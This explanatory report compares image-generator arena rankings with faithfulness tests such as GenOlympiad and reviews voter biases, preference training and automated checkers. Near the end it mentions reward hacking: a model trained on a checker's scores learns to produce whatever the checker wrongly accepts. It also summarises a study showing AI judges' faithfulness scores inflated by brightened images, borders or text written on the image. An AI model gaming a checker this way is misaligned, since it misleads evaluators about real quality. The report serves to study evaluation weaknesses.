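Arena leaderboards measure instruction following only indirectly. A model's score shows how often visitors prefer its outputs, and the models they prefer mostly do well on tests of faithfulness. But the order of the best models can be quite different on the leaderboards and the tests. Nano Banana Pro beat every other image generator on a strict test of faithfulness in October 2026, but ranked only 23rd in the art category of Arena's image leaderboard in November.

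### Two claims about a ranking

Someone who cites a leaderboard may mean that people prefer the top model's outputs, or that the top model follows instructions best. If most visitors choose the four-bottle still life over the correct snapshot, a ranking that puts the still life's generator first is an accurate measure of preference but not of instruction following.

There is good evidence that arenas measure preference reliably. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the generator's developers built their own copy of Arena's image arena, with similar prompts and blind votes. The votes in this copy reportedly ranked the models in exactly the same order as Arena's (a rank correlation of 1.0). This agreement doesn't show that either group of voters rewarded faithfulness to the prompt, because two groups who share a taste for warm light would also agree.

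News reports sometimes distinguish users' preferences from a model's ability. The weekly summary of Arena's rankings in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

### A simulated leaderboard

To test how much attractiveness could affect a score, Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their 47-person study of faces to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and AI-generated faces. From each set of four faces, the researchers picked one photograph and one generated face that was more attractive. The generated faces had an average attractiveness rating of 67.9 out of 100, against 34.1 for the photographs. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

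The researchers then reversed the selection so that the photographs were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7). The photographs led by only about 12 points, winning 52% of comparisons.

The two leads differ partly because the gap in attractiveness was much larger the first time (33.8 points against 9.8). Suppose the generated faces' lead is a fixed amount $s$ plus $k$ Elo points for each point of attractiveness. Then

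$$124 = s + 33.8k \quad \text{and} \quad -12 = s - 9.8k$$

which gives $k \approx 3.1$ and $s \approx 19$. On this reading, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 points, and generated faces would have a small lead even if the photographs were equally attractive. Two results can't show whether the relationship really is a straight line, so these figures are rough.

The simulation did not test instruction following, because participants had no prompts to check the faces against. The lead was also large partly because the researchers chose the faces using attractiveness ratings from the same people who had ranked them. They describe the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

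The effect would be smaller on a real leaderboard, because many prompts don't ask for a face. Suppose one prompt in five does, the generator with the more attractive faces wins 67% of those comparisons, and the two generators are otherwise even. That generator would win 53.4% of all comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 24 points. This lead is small, but scores in the middle of a leaderboard are close together. In the overall image ranking that Arena (2026) published on 3 June, an extra 24 points would have moved the model in 27th place up to 18th.

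### The Text-to-Image Arena

Arena ranks image generators with the same kind of blind battles it uses for text. The June ranking covered 66 models and drew on almost 5.4 million votes.

After analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena introduced seven categories, each with its own ranking: commercial design, 3D imaging, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic and cinematic images, art, portraits, and text rendering. A prompt can belong to several categories. About 43% of prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D images.

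A model's rank can vary between categories. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. Category rankings still come from votes on overall preference, because Arena changes which prompts it counts but asks voters the same question.

The text-rendering category probably comes closest to measuring faithfulness, since anyone can see whether a sign is misspelled. The Boogu-Image team compared two versions of its generator in its own arena. On text-rendering prompts, the version that first expands the prompt, spelling out the exact words to draw, clearly beat the ordinary version. The team credits the win to more correct text. If that is right, voters reward faithfulness when they can check it at a glance.

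Many other prompts are much harder to check. One of Arena's examples is a request for an "award-winning" photograph of a misty morning in a Danish village, with details including a bicycle with chipped blue paint, rye bread and wildflowers in its basket, a black cat with faint mud splatters, a cracked windowpane, and a frayed scarf on a fence. Few visitors will check two images for every item. Beauty is also part of the request, so a visitor who votes for the more beautiful image is partly rewarding instruction following.

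Arena has style control for text, but its description of its image leaderboard mentions no comparable adjustment for looks and no separate question about faithfulness. Artificial Analysis originally asked voters about faithfulness but now asks about preference. The much smaller BAFIS arena had a separate question about faithfulness.

### Careless votes and shared tastes

When Arena filtered out the 15% of image prompts that weren't sensible requests, strong models' scores rose and weak models' scores fell. This is what we would expect if votes on such prompts were close to random. If a share $e$ of voters choose at random, and the rest choose model A with probability $p$, then A wins

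$$(1 - e) \times p + e \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

of comparisons. Random votes pull every result towards 50%, so they make the gaps between models smaller but don't change their order.

A taste that many voters share can change how models rank. Suppose model A follows prompts better than model B but makes plainer images. Half the voters judge carefully and choose A 60% of the time, while the other half only glance at the images. If the second group votes at random, A wins 55% of comparisons and ranks above B. If that group chooses B's prettier images 70% of the time, A wins 45% and ranks below B. More votes would make the wrong order look more certain, and the prompt filter wouldn't help because the prompts aren't the problem.

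Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the matter, claims that Arena's voters skim answers for two seconds and choose whichever is longer, more heavily formatted or full of emoji. It reviewed 500 votes from the text arena and disagreed with 52% of them.

In one of Surge AI's examples, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. That is clearly wrong, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. But the 52% figure is based on Surge AI's own judgments, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two good answers is better.

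Votes in the text arena are not all random. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that the stronger of two models won about 67% of decisive votes, and defining "stronger" from votes cast in other weeks made little difference to the study's results. Most voters therefore respond to real differences between the answers, which could be in style as well as accuracy.

### Comparing arenas with a test of faithfulness

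If arena visitors mostly rewarded faithfulness to the prompt, arena rankings should resemble rankings from tests of instruction following. Older tests are no longer much use for this comparison. On GenEval, for example, scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents a much harder test of 801 prompts. In one, the model must draw a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing at the setting sun. For many prompts, an automated grader marks the evidence in the image and a program then checks it. For the compass, the grader extends the line of the needle, and the program checks whether the line crosses the sun. The grader agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. A model's strict score is the percentage of tasks in which its image meets every hard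 requirement, and its relaxed score also gives partial credit.

Hu and colleagues report a strong correlation between their relaxed scores and the scores from three arenas. They single out Nano Banana Pro as an exception because it leads their test but ranks only in the middle of the arenas. The table compares eight of the models they tested with the art ranking that Arena (2026) published on 29 November.

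| Generator | Strict score | Relaxed score | Rank in Arena's art category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 23 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 14.9 | 29.6 | 1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 58 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 3.5 | 7.7 | 85 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 | 5.7 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3 | 4.5 | 83 |

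Across all eight generators, the relaxed scores and the art ranking have a rank correlation of 0.76. Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the four strongest generators and the four weakest. Among the top four alone, the correlation is −0.4, although four models are far too few to conclude much from that figure. An arena ranking can therefore correlate strongly with such scores across a wide range of models and still be of little help in identifying the most faithful of the leading generators.

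Sunburst and Seedream 5.0 Pro did about equally well on the test, but Sunburst leads by 164 points in the art category, so it should win about 72% of comparisons between the two. An AI judge also gave Sunburst a higher aesthetics score, 5.51 out of 10 against 4.62. Looks could explain the lead, and they probably should count for a lot in an art category. But similar scores on the test's very hard prompts don't guarantee that the two generators follow visitors' prompts equally well.

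The test also measures how well a generator works out what to draw. Nano Banana Pro's largest advantage over Sunburst is on prompts that require this, such as one asking for 23 dice that add up to 131. Its strict score on these prompts is 38.1, against 6.5 for Sunburst. Sunburst leads on spatial reasoning, 18.4 to 11.2. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts before Sunburst drew them, Sunburst's overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, so many of its failures seem to come from failing to work out what to draw. This explanation doesn't apply to prompts that already specify what to draw, such as one cookie and five bottles.

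The choice of prompts may also have affected the ranking. Hu and colleagues based their model examples on typical failures of GPT-Image-2 and kept only prompts that were hard for a group of five generators that included it. This may have lowered the scores of GPT-Image-2 and of relatives such as Sunburst that share its weaknesses. Nano Banana Pro was not one of the five generators, though another model from its family was.

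For image editing, the agreement between a test and Arena depends heavily on how the test is scored. *GenArena* (2026) used the prompts from an existing editing test, GEdit-Bench. When GPT-4.1 scored each edited image individually, the resulting ranking correlated with Arena's at only 0.36. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, compared the images in pairs, the correlation was 0.86. A weak correlation can therefore come from poor scoring as well as from voters who care about something else. But the stronger correlation doesn't prove that the paired method measures faithfulness better, because *GenArena* treats Arena's ranking as the right answer, and an AI judge that favored polish as people do would match that ranking well.

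### Private tests and training on votes

Developers have good reason to care about their arena rank. In August 2026, Microsoft AI announced its new image generator under the headline *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The model scored 79 points higher than its predecessor overall and 91 points higher in text rendering. The larger gain in text rendering suggests that the model improved in more than looks.

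*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how developers pursue a high rank, and it concerns the text arena. It examined about 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the arena.

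Picking the best of many versions can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove this advantage. The second is that versions differ in style, and the developer keeps the one voters like best. This is the best-of-n search described earlier, with voters in place of the reward model. New votes won't remove this advantage because they reflect the same taste.

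Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The result is consistent with their view that this is overfitting to the arena, but the training may also have made the answers more useful to people with similar questions.

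The arena's operators rejected the charge of unfair treatment, replying that any developer could submit models for testing and that one company's decision to submit more did not unfairly disadvantage others. This reply addresses only fairness between companies. If every company tuned its models to voters' tastes, the ranking would be fair but could still be a poor measure of instruction following.

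Training for preference can raise scores on the image leaderboard too. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev] with rewards based on votes and on written criteria, then entered it in live battles. Its score rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 after the first stage of training and 1202.1 after the last, so the final version should beat the original in about 60% of comparisons. Some of this gain may come from better faithfulness rather than better looks, but the score doesn't show how much. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues found that the developers of at least 10 of the 18 models on Arena's open-weight image leaderboard had used some form of preference-based training.

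### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, and it ranked near the top. It wrote long, chatty answers. Surge AI gives the example of someone asking what time it is and getting bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but no direct answer. Meta's public release behaved differently and ranked far lower when the arena added it.

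The arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version had been customized to appeal to voters. They published a sample of its battles so that people could judge the answers, and changed their rules for submissions.

Maverick's high rank was probably an accurate measure of preference, since visitors had voted for the tested version's answers. But it was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and because the rank was weak evidence of how well either version followed instructions. Publishing the right model name fixes only the confusion between versions.

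### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time, though this seems to affect the ranking less than one might expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of text models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that visitors often judged in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

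When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. Higher standards therefore didn't make the ranking a less reliable measure of preference. It's impossible to tell from the study whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at noticing faults.

The results also show that models can gain hundreds of arena points while a similar share of people remain dissatisfied with the answers they get. The average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles, compared with 19.4% earlier.

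For images, this matters most when prompts are difficult. Nano Banana Pro and Sunburst have strict scores of 23.9 and 14.9 on *GenOlympiad*'s prompts, so if their failures are independent, both would miss at least one hard requirement in about 65% of comparisons. Visitors can then press "both are bad", but those who pick a winner may well choose by looks, since both images break the prompt.

### The case for arenas

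Arenas still have advantages over tests of faithfulness. Visitors write their own prompts, whereas those in *GenOlympiad* average 199 words and were chosen because generators fail at them. One is for an image of 23 dice that add up to 131, which few people need. New prompts also keep arriving, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular questions. Singh and colleagues criticize the arena's policies but credit it with being able to keep up with better models and new uses.

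Blind voting also helps. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites it as a reason to trust Arena's ranking, which placed Alibaba's generator ninth in April 2026. But regular visitors may still learn to recognize a generator's style.

People can reasonably care about how an image looks. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew each picture by writing code for a web page. Its strict score of 40.5 was far higher than any image generator's, so a ranking based on this test alone would put it first. Its drawings scored 4.61 for aesthetics, well below Sunburst's 5.51 but almost the same as Seedream 5.0 Pro's. GPT-6 Astra may be the best choice for an exact diagram, but someone who wants a photograph of a misty village, or a picture of a cookie and five bottles to hang on a wall, would probably prefer an image generator, even if it sometimes leaves out a bottle.

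## Which ways of asking and scoring reduce the distortion?

Asking separately about looks and faithfulness reduces the distortion, and so does checking the prompt's requirements one at a time. Neither removes it completely. People still see how attractive an image is when they judge its faithfulness, and automated checkers have their own biases. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers rarely have people judge the same outputs with and without these methods.

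### Separate questions

*Emu* (Dai, Hou et al., 2023) separately measured the visual appeal and faithfulness of images from a generator that Meta had tuned on 2,000 exceptionally attractive images. To judge appeal, annotators compared its images with those of the untuned version without seeing the prompt. To judge faithfulness, they saw the prompt and had instructions to ignore appeal.

| Prompts | Question | Tuned version wins | Untuned version wins | Ties |
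|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts, a standard test set | Appeal | 82.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| PartiPrompts, a standard test set | Faithfulness | 36.7% | 21.0% | 42.3% |
| Based on real users' prompts | Appeal | 91.2% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Based on real users' prompts | Faithfulness | 47.9% | 18.5% | 33.6% |

A single preference question would probably have produced a lopsided win for the tuned version. It would have hidden that annotators often saw no difference in faithfulness.

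The tuned version still won on faithfulness. Dai and colleagues suggest that it learned to follow prompts better because people had written the captions of the 2,000 images by hand. A halo effect could produce the same result, since annotators may not be able to ignore beauty even when told to.

Hiding the prompt keeps faithfulness from influencing ratings of appeal, but raters must see an image to check its content, so its appeal can still influence their ratings of faithfulness. In the study of faces described earlier, asking about fidelity instead of taste may have weakened the influence of attractiveness, but it didn't remove it.

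Some teams don't hide the prompt. In the human evaluation for *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on a small video generator, raters could see the prompt while scoring both fidelity (how coherent and plausible the videos looked) and prompt following. They had to ignore it when scoring fidelity. Across the eight generators, the two scores correlate at 0.95. As with the earlier correlations, this may be because better generators are better at both.

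The two questions sometimes produced different results. HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX-Video 2 had almost the same fidelity score (1043.8 and 1043.7), but HunyuanVideo-1.5 led by 40 points on prompt following, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. With only 40 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

The main drawback of separate questions is that they take more judging time. Using different raters for each question costs more than asking one person both, but it prevents a rater's first answer from influencing the second.

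### Required reasons

Raters might rely less on first impressions if they have to explain their choices. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare language models' replies in role-played social situations, such as a tense reunion between two former colleagues. Annotators judged nine aspects of each pair. Under the guidelines, they had to justify their choices by citing specific content and could not use vague praise such as "more thorough".

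In *Social Arena*, the winning reply was longer than the losing one in only 51.05% of comparisons, while in RSI Arena the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. But replies in *Social Arena* were short by design and had little formatting, so length had less chance to affect the votes. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of short replies, detailed criteria and required reasons. They had no comparison group that voted without giving reasons, so we can't tell whether requiring reasons made any difference.

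People can also invent reasons for a choice they have already made. Compar:IA voters who saw a stored answer appear all at once were more likely to call it superficial or incorrect, although its words were the same. Requiring concrete evidence should make such reasons harder to invent. An arena could test this by requiring reasons from a random half of its voters and comparing how often each half picks the longer answer.

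This procedure is expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on annotators for 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote.

### Breaking the prompt into questions

Several automated methods replace the general question "Does this match?" with a list of small ones. Examples are TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG). One model turns the prompt into questions, and another model looks at the image and answers them. For "one cookie to the left of five green bottles", a DSG-style list might look like this:

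| | Question | Counts only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a cookie? | – |
| 2 | Is there exactly one cookie? | 1 is yes |
| 3 | Are there bottles? | – |
| 4 | Are there exactly five bottles? | 3 is yes |
| 5 | Are the bottles green? | 3 is yes |
| 6 | Is the cookie to the left of the bottles? | 1 and 3 are yes |

The score is the share of questions answered "yes". An image with four green bottles in the right place scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the image has a cookie but no bottles, questions 4 to 6 automatically count as "no", and it scores 2/6. Without that rule, the answering model could wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether the missing bottles are green. None of the questions is about light, so a warm glow doesn't raise the score unless it affects the model's answers.

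VQAScore turns the whole prompt into a single question instead of a list, roughly "Does this image show one cookie to the left of five green bottles?". The score is the probability that the answering model assigns to "yes". This is simpler and avoids mistakes in splitting up the prompt, but a low score doesn't show which requirement failed.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scoring methods with human ratings of how well 2,400 images matched their prompts. The table shows rank correlations for some of the methods.

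| Method | Complex prompts | Counting | Position in the picture | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| TIFA | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| DSG | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| ImageReward | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| PickScore | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

VQAScore did best on complex prompts, but no method was best at everything. The reward model ImageReward beat all the question-based methods on texture and came close to the best of them on counting. Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based scores often cluster near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell good images apart.

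The low figures for the aesthetics predictor suggest that visual appeal had little influence on these human ratings. This is weak evidence against a halo effect, because the images came from Stable Diffusion and methods built on it and may not have differed much in appeal.

### From a list of answers to one score

Soft-TIFA, a newer version of TIFA, uses the probability of each correct answer instead of a yes or no. Suppose the answering model assigns the still life probabilities of 0.98 for a cookie, 0.95 for exactly one, 0.99 for bottles and 0.10 for exactly five. The average is 0.76, which is high for an image that breaks the prompt. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, is 0.55. It falls sharply when any one requirement fails, so it better reflects whether the image satisfies the whole prompt.

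The way scores are averaged can change the result substantially. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 79% on GenEval2, a test with 800 prompts, by the ordinary average but only 34% by the geometric mean.

Their own system, EPIC, uses such checks to improve images. It splits the prompt into requirements once, checks each image against them, and edits or redraws any image that fails one. This raised the geometric-mean score on GenEval2 from 34% to 71%.

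On another set of prompts, DrawBench, different scores gave opposite verdicts on EPIC:

| Measure | Single image | After EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, geometric mean | 65.3 | 77.6 |
| VQAScore | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| ImageReward | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| HPSv3 | 11.0 | 10.6 |

The two reward models' scores suggest that EPIC made the images worse. Mun and colleagues also had 25 volunteers compare the images, first on visual quality and then on faithfulness, with the prompt beneath the second question. With ties counted as half a win, EPIC won 51.3% of the comparisons on quality and 54.1% on faithfulness, but neither result was statistically significant.

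So people did not clearly confirm the gain the checks measured. They may have missed small corrections, or the checks may have given higher scores for changes that hardly matter to people.

### Mistakes in the checks

A list of questions can miss some of a prompt's requirements. According to an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, EPIC's lists covered every requirement for 98% of the GenEval2 prompts but only 74% of the DrawBench prompts. The DrawBench lists tended to omit poses, style, roles and the overall composition. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the model that wrote the lists, the DrawBench figure rose to 82%, though this may be an overestimate because GPT-5.6 Sol was auditing its own work.

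The checks also make errors. In a second audit, EPIC was right 91.7% of the time when it marked a requirement as satisfied, but it marked only 61.8% of the satisfied requirements as such. If the errors are independent and a prompt has four requirements, an image that passes all four checks satisfies the prompt about 71% of the time ($0.917^4$), and a fully correct image passes all four only about 15% of the time ($0.618^4$). EPIC deliberately treats uncertain cases as failures, so a less cautious checker could reject fewer correct images but accept more wrong ones.

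Checkers also become outdated as generators change. The original GenEval test, which uses older recognition models, rejected 227 of EPIC's images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied the prompt.

### Biases of automated judges

Many developers now have a general model for images and text rate faithfulness directly. These judges are cheap, but an image's looks can bias their scores too. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed the appearance of 500 generated images in various ways and had nine AI judges score them again. This is close to the two-style test that nobody seems to have run on people, since brightening an image doesn't change how many bottles it contains.

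Among the six judges with full results, brightening images raised the average faithfulness score in 26 of 30 combinations of judge and subject matter. The increases were mostly about 0.1 points or less, so they would matter mainly when comparing images of similar faithfulness. Some of the increase might be fair if objects in the dark images were hard to recognize. A beauty filter on images of people had no consistent effect, raising the scores from five judges and lowering those from four.

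Writing the prompt on the image raised scores more reliably. The average score that LLaVA-1.5, an older judge, gave animal pictures rose from 0.83 to 1.74. This would hardly fool a person, so automated judges can have weaknesses that human raters don't share.

Telling a judge to ignore looks doesn't work well. When Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, brightening images raised its scores by 5.9% with the usual instructions, 6.2% when they told it to disregard superficial changes, and 5.7% when they had it reason step by step. Describing the brightening to the judge cut the increase to 0.8%, but black borders still raised scores by 5.6% when the judge had a description of them. Real images also differ in more ways than anyone could describe in advance.

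### Making a judge look for evidence

Judges may do better if they first have to answer concrete questions about the image. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-Ended Image Quality Perception*, applied this idea to unusual qualities such as "tactile satisfaction". A judge unfamiliar with a quality may instead rate how good the image looks overall. Tang and colleagues measured this by taking the images that people rated 3 or lower out of 5 for the quality and counting how many the judge rated 4 or higher.

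The PACE system splits the quality being judged into three to five visible aspects and writes questions about each, while a second AI agent rejects questions that are vague or can't be answered from the image. People then rate four sample images. PACE uses the best and worst of these as reference points, and half of a new image's score depends on how it compares with them.

PACE reduced the share of falsely high scores from 44.4% to 8.6%. But part of this drop may come from the way it calculates scores:

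$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{low}} + (Y_{\text{high}} - Y_{\text{low}}) \times \alpha$$

Here $Y_{\text{low}}$ and $Y_{\text{high}}$ are people's ratings of the two reference images, and $\alpha$ is PACE's assessment of the new image, from 0 to 1. No image can score higher than the higher-rated reference. If people rated that reference 3.8, PACE could not give any image a 4, and its share of falsely high scores would be zero even if its assessments were useless. The sample images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator, so low ratings are quite possible.

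Rank correlation with human ratings is a better check, because limiting the range of the scores doesn't change their order. On six standard sets of ratings for ordinary image quality, PACE did better than the same AI model scoring images directly. The correlation rose from 0.522 to 0.776 on KADID and from 0.615 to 0.760 on LIVE-Wild, but only from 0.744 to 0.758 on AGIQA-3K, the one set of AI-generated images. Tang and colleagues didn't test faithfulness to a prompt, but the same approach should be easier there because the prompt already lists most of what to check.

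### Why agreement with an arena proves little

Automated judges agree with people more often when they compare two images than when they score each one separately. In *GenArena*, switching to comparisons raised Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement with people's choices from 49.1% to 60.5% for generated images and from 58.3% to 83.7% on a test of image editing. The model's verdicts also varied less when the researchers repeated the same comparison. However, Hwang and colleagues found that manipulated images gained an advantage in pairwise comparisons too.

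As explained earlier, the correlation of 0.86 between *GenArena*'s ranking of image editors and Arena's doesn't prove that the judge measures faithfulness. A simple calculation shows how little it proves. Suppose an arena score is the sum of a model's appeal $A$ and its faithfulness $F$, which vary equally across models and have a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation between appeal alone and the arena score is then

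$$\frac{1 + \rho}{\sqrt{2(1 + \rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, this equals 0.87, so a judge that measured only beauty or only faithfulness would agree with the arena about as well as *GenArena* does.

The agreement also depends on the task. With *GenArena*'s own prompts, the correlation with Arena was 0.87 for basic edits but 0.50 for images that combine several reference pictures. A better test of a judge would use pairs in which one image is prettier and the other follows the prompt better, and compare the judge's choices with those of people who have checked the details.

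### Correcting scores afterwards

If a score rewards something it shouldn't, an analyst can try to remove that part, as style control does for length and formatting. Mannering and colleagues proposed a correction for reward models that favour attractive faces, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For a score $S$ and attractiveness $A$, it is

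$$I(S;A) = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a) \log_2 \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)\,p(a)}$$

Suppose half of all faces are attractive and half get a high score. If 70% of the high-scoring faces are attractive and 30% of the low-scoring ones are, the mutual information is about 0.12 bits. If both shares are 50%, knowing the score doesn't help predict attractiveness, and the mutual information is zero. The correction is meant to bring the mutual information closer to zero.

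It lowered the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.33 to 0.09. The share of the variation in scores that goes along with attractiveness, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 11% to less than 1%.

The correction works only for an attribute that someone has measured. Measuring attractiveness requires human labels or a model that predicts them, and correcting for it would leave a preference for warm light or sharp detail largely untouched. The correction can also remove too much. If a prompt asks for a glamorous film star, attractiveness is part of following the prompt, so a corrected score may undervalue the right image. A lower correlation with attractiveness therefore doesn't show that a score measures faithfulness better.

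### Choosing a remedy

To measure both preference and faithfulness, leaderboard operators could ask a random tenth of voters which output follows the prompt better, and publish the answers as a second ranking. With 1,000 such votes between two models, the margin of error is about three percentage points, enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. Asking every voter for written reasons would drive away many volunteers. Corrections for measured features also suit leaderboards, but readers should be able to see the uncorrected ranking, since the correction may remove real differences in quality.

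Cost matters more for a training set. At *Social Arena*'s price, the 798,090 comparisons in HPD v2 would have cost about $6 million. Automated checks are much cheaper, and developers can keep the results separate from the visual appeal labels and decide later how to weigh the two. But a model trained on a checker's scores tends to learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts, so people should regularly inspect the highest-scoring images. Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for attractive faces, is also more useful for a training set than in a small study, because training can amplify a small bias.

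A small study can rely on careful human raters, with one group judging appeal without seeing the prompt, another judging faithfulness to the prompt, and a third counting objects such as bottles. For long prompts, reference photographs or a list of specific questions would make checking easier. An automated judge saves little money on a few hundred images, and researchers would also have to check it for errors.
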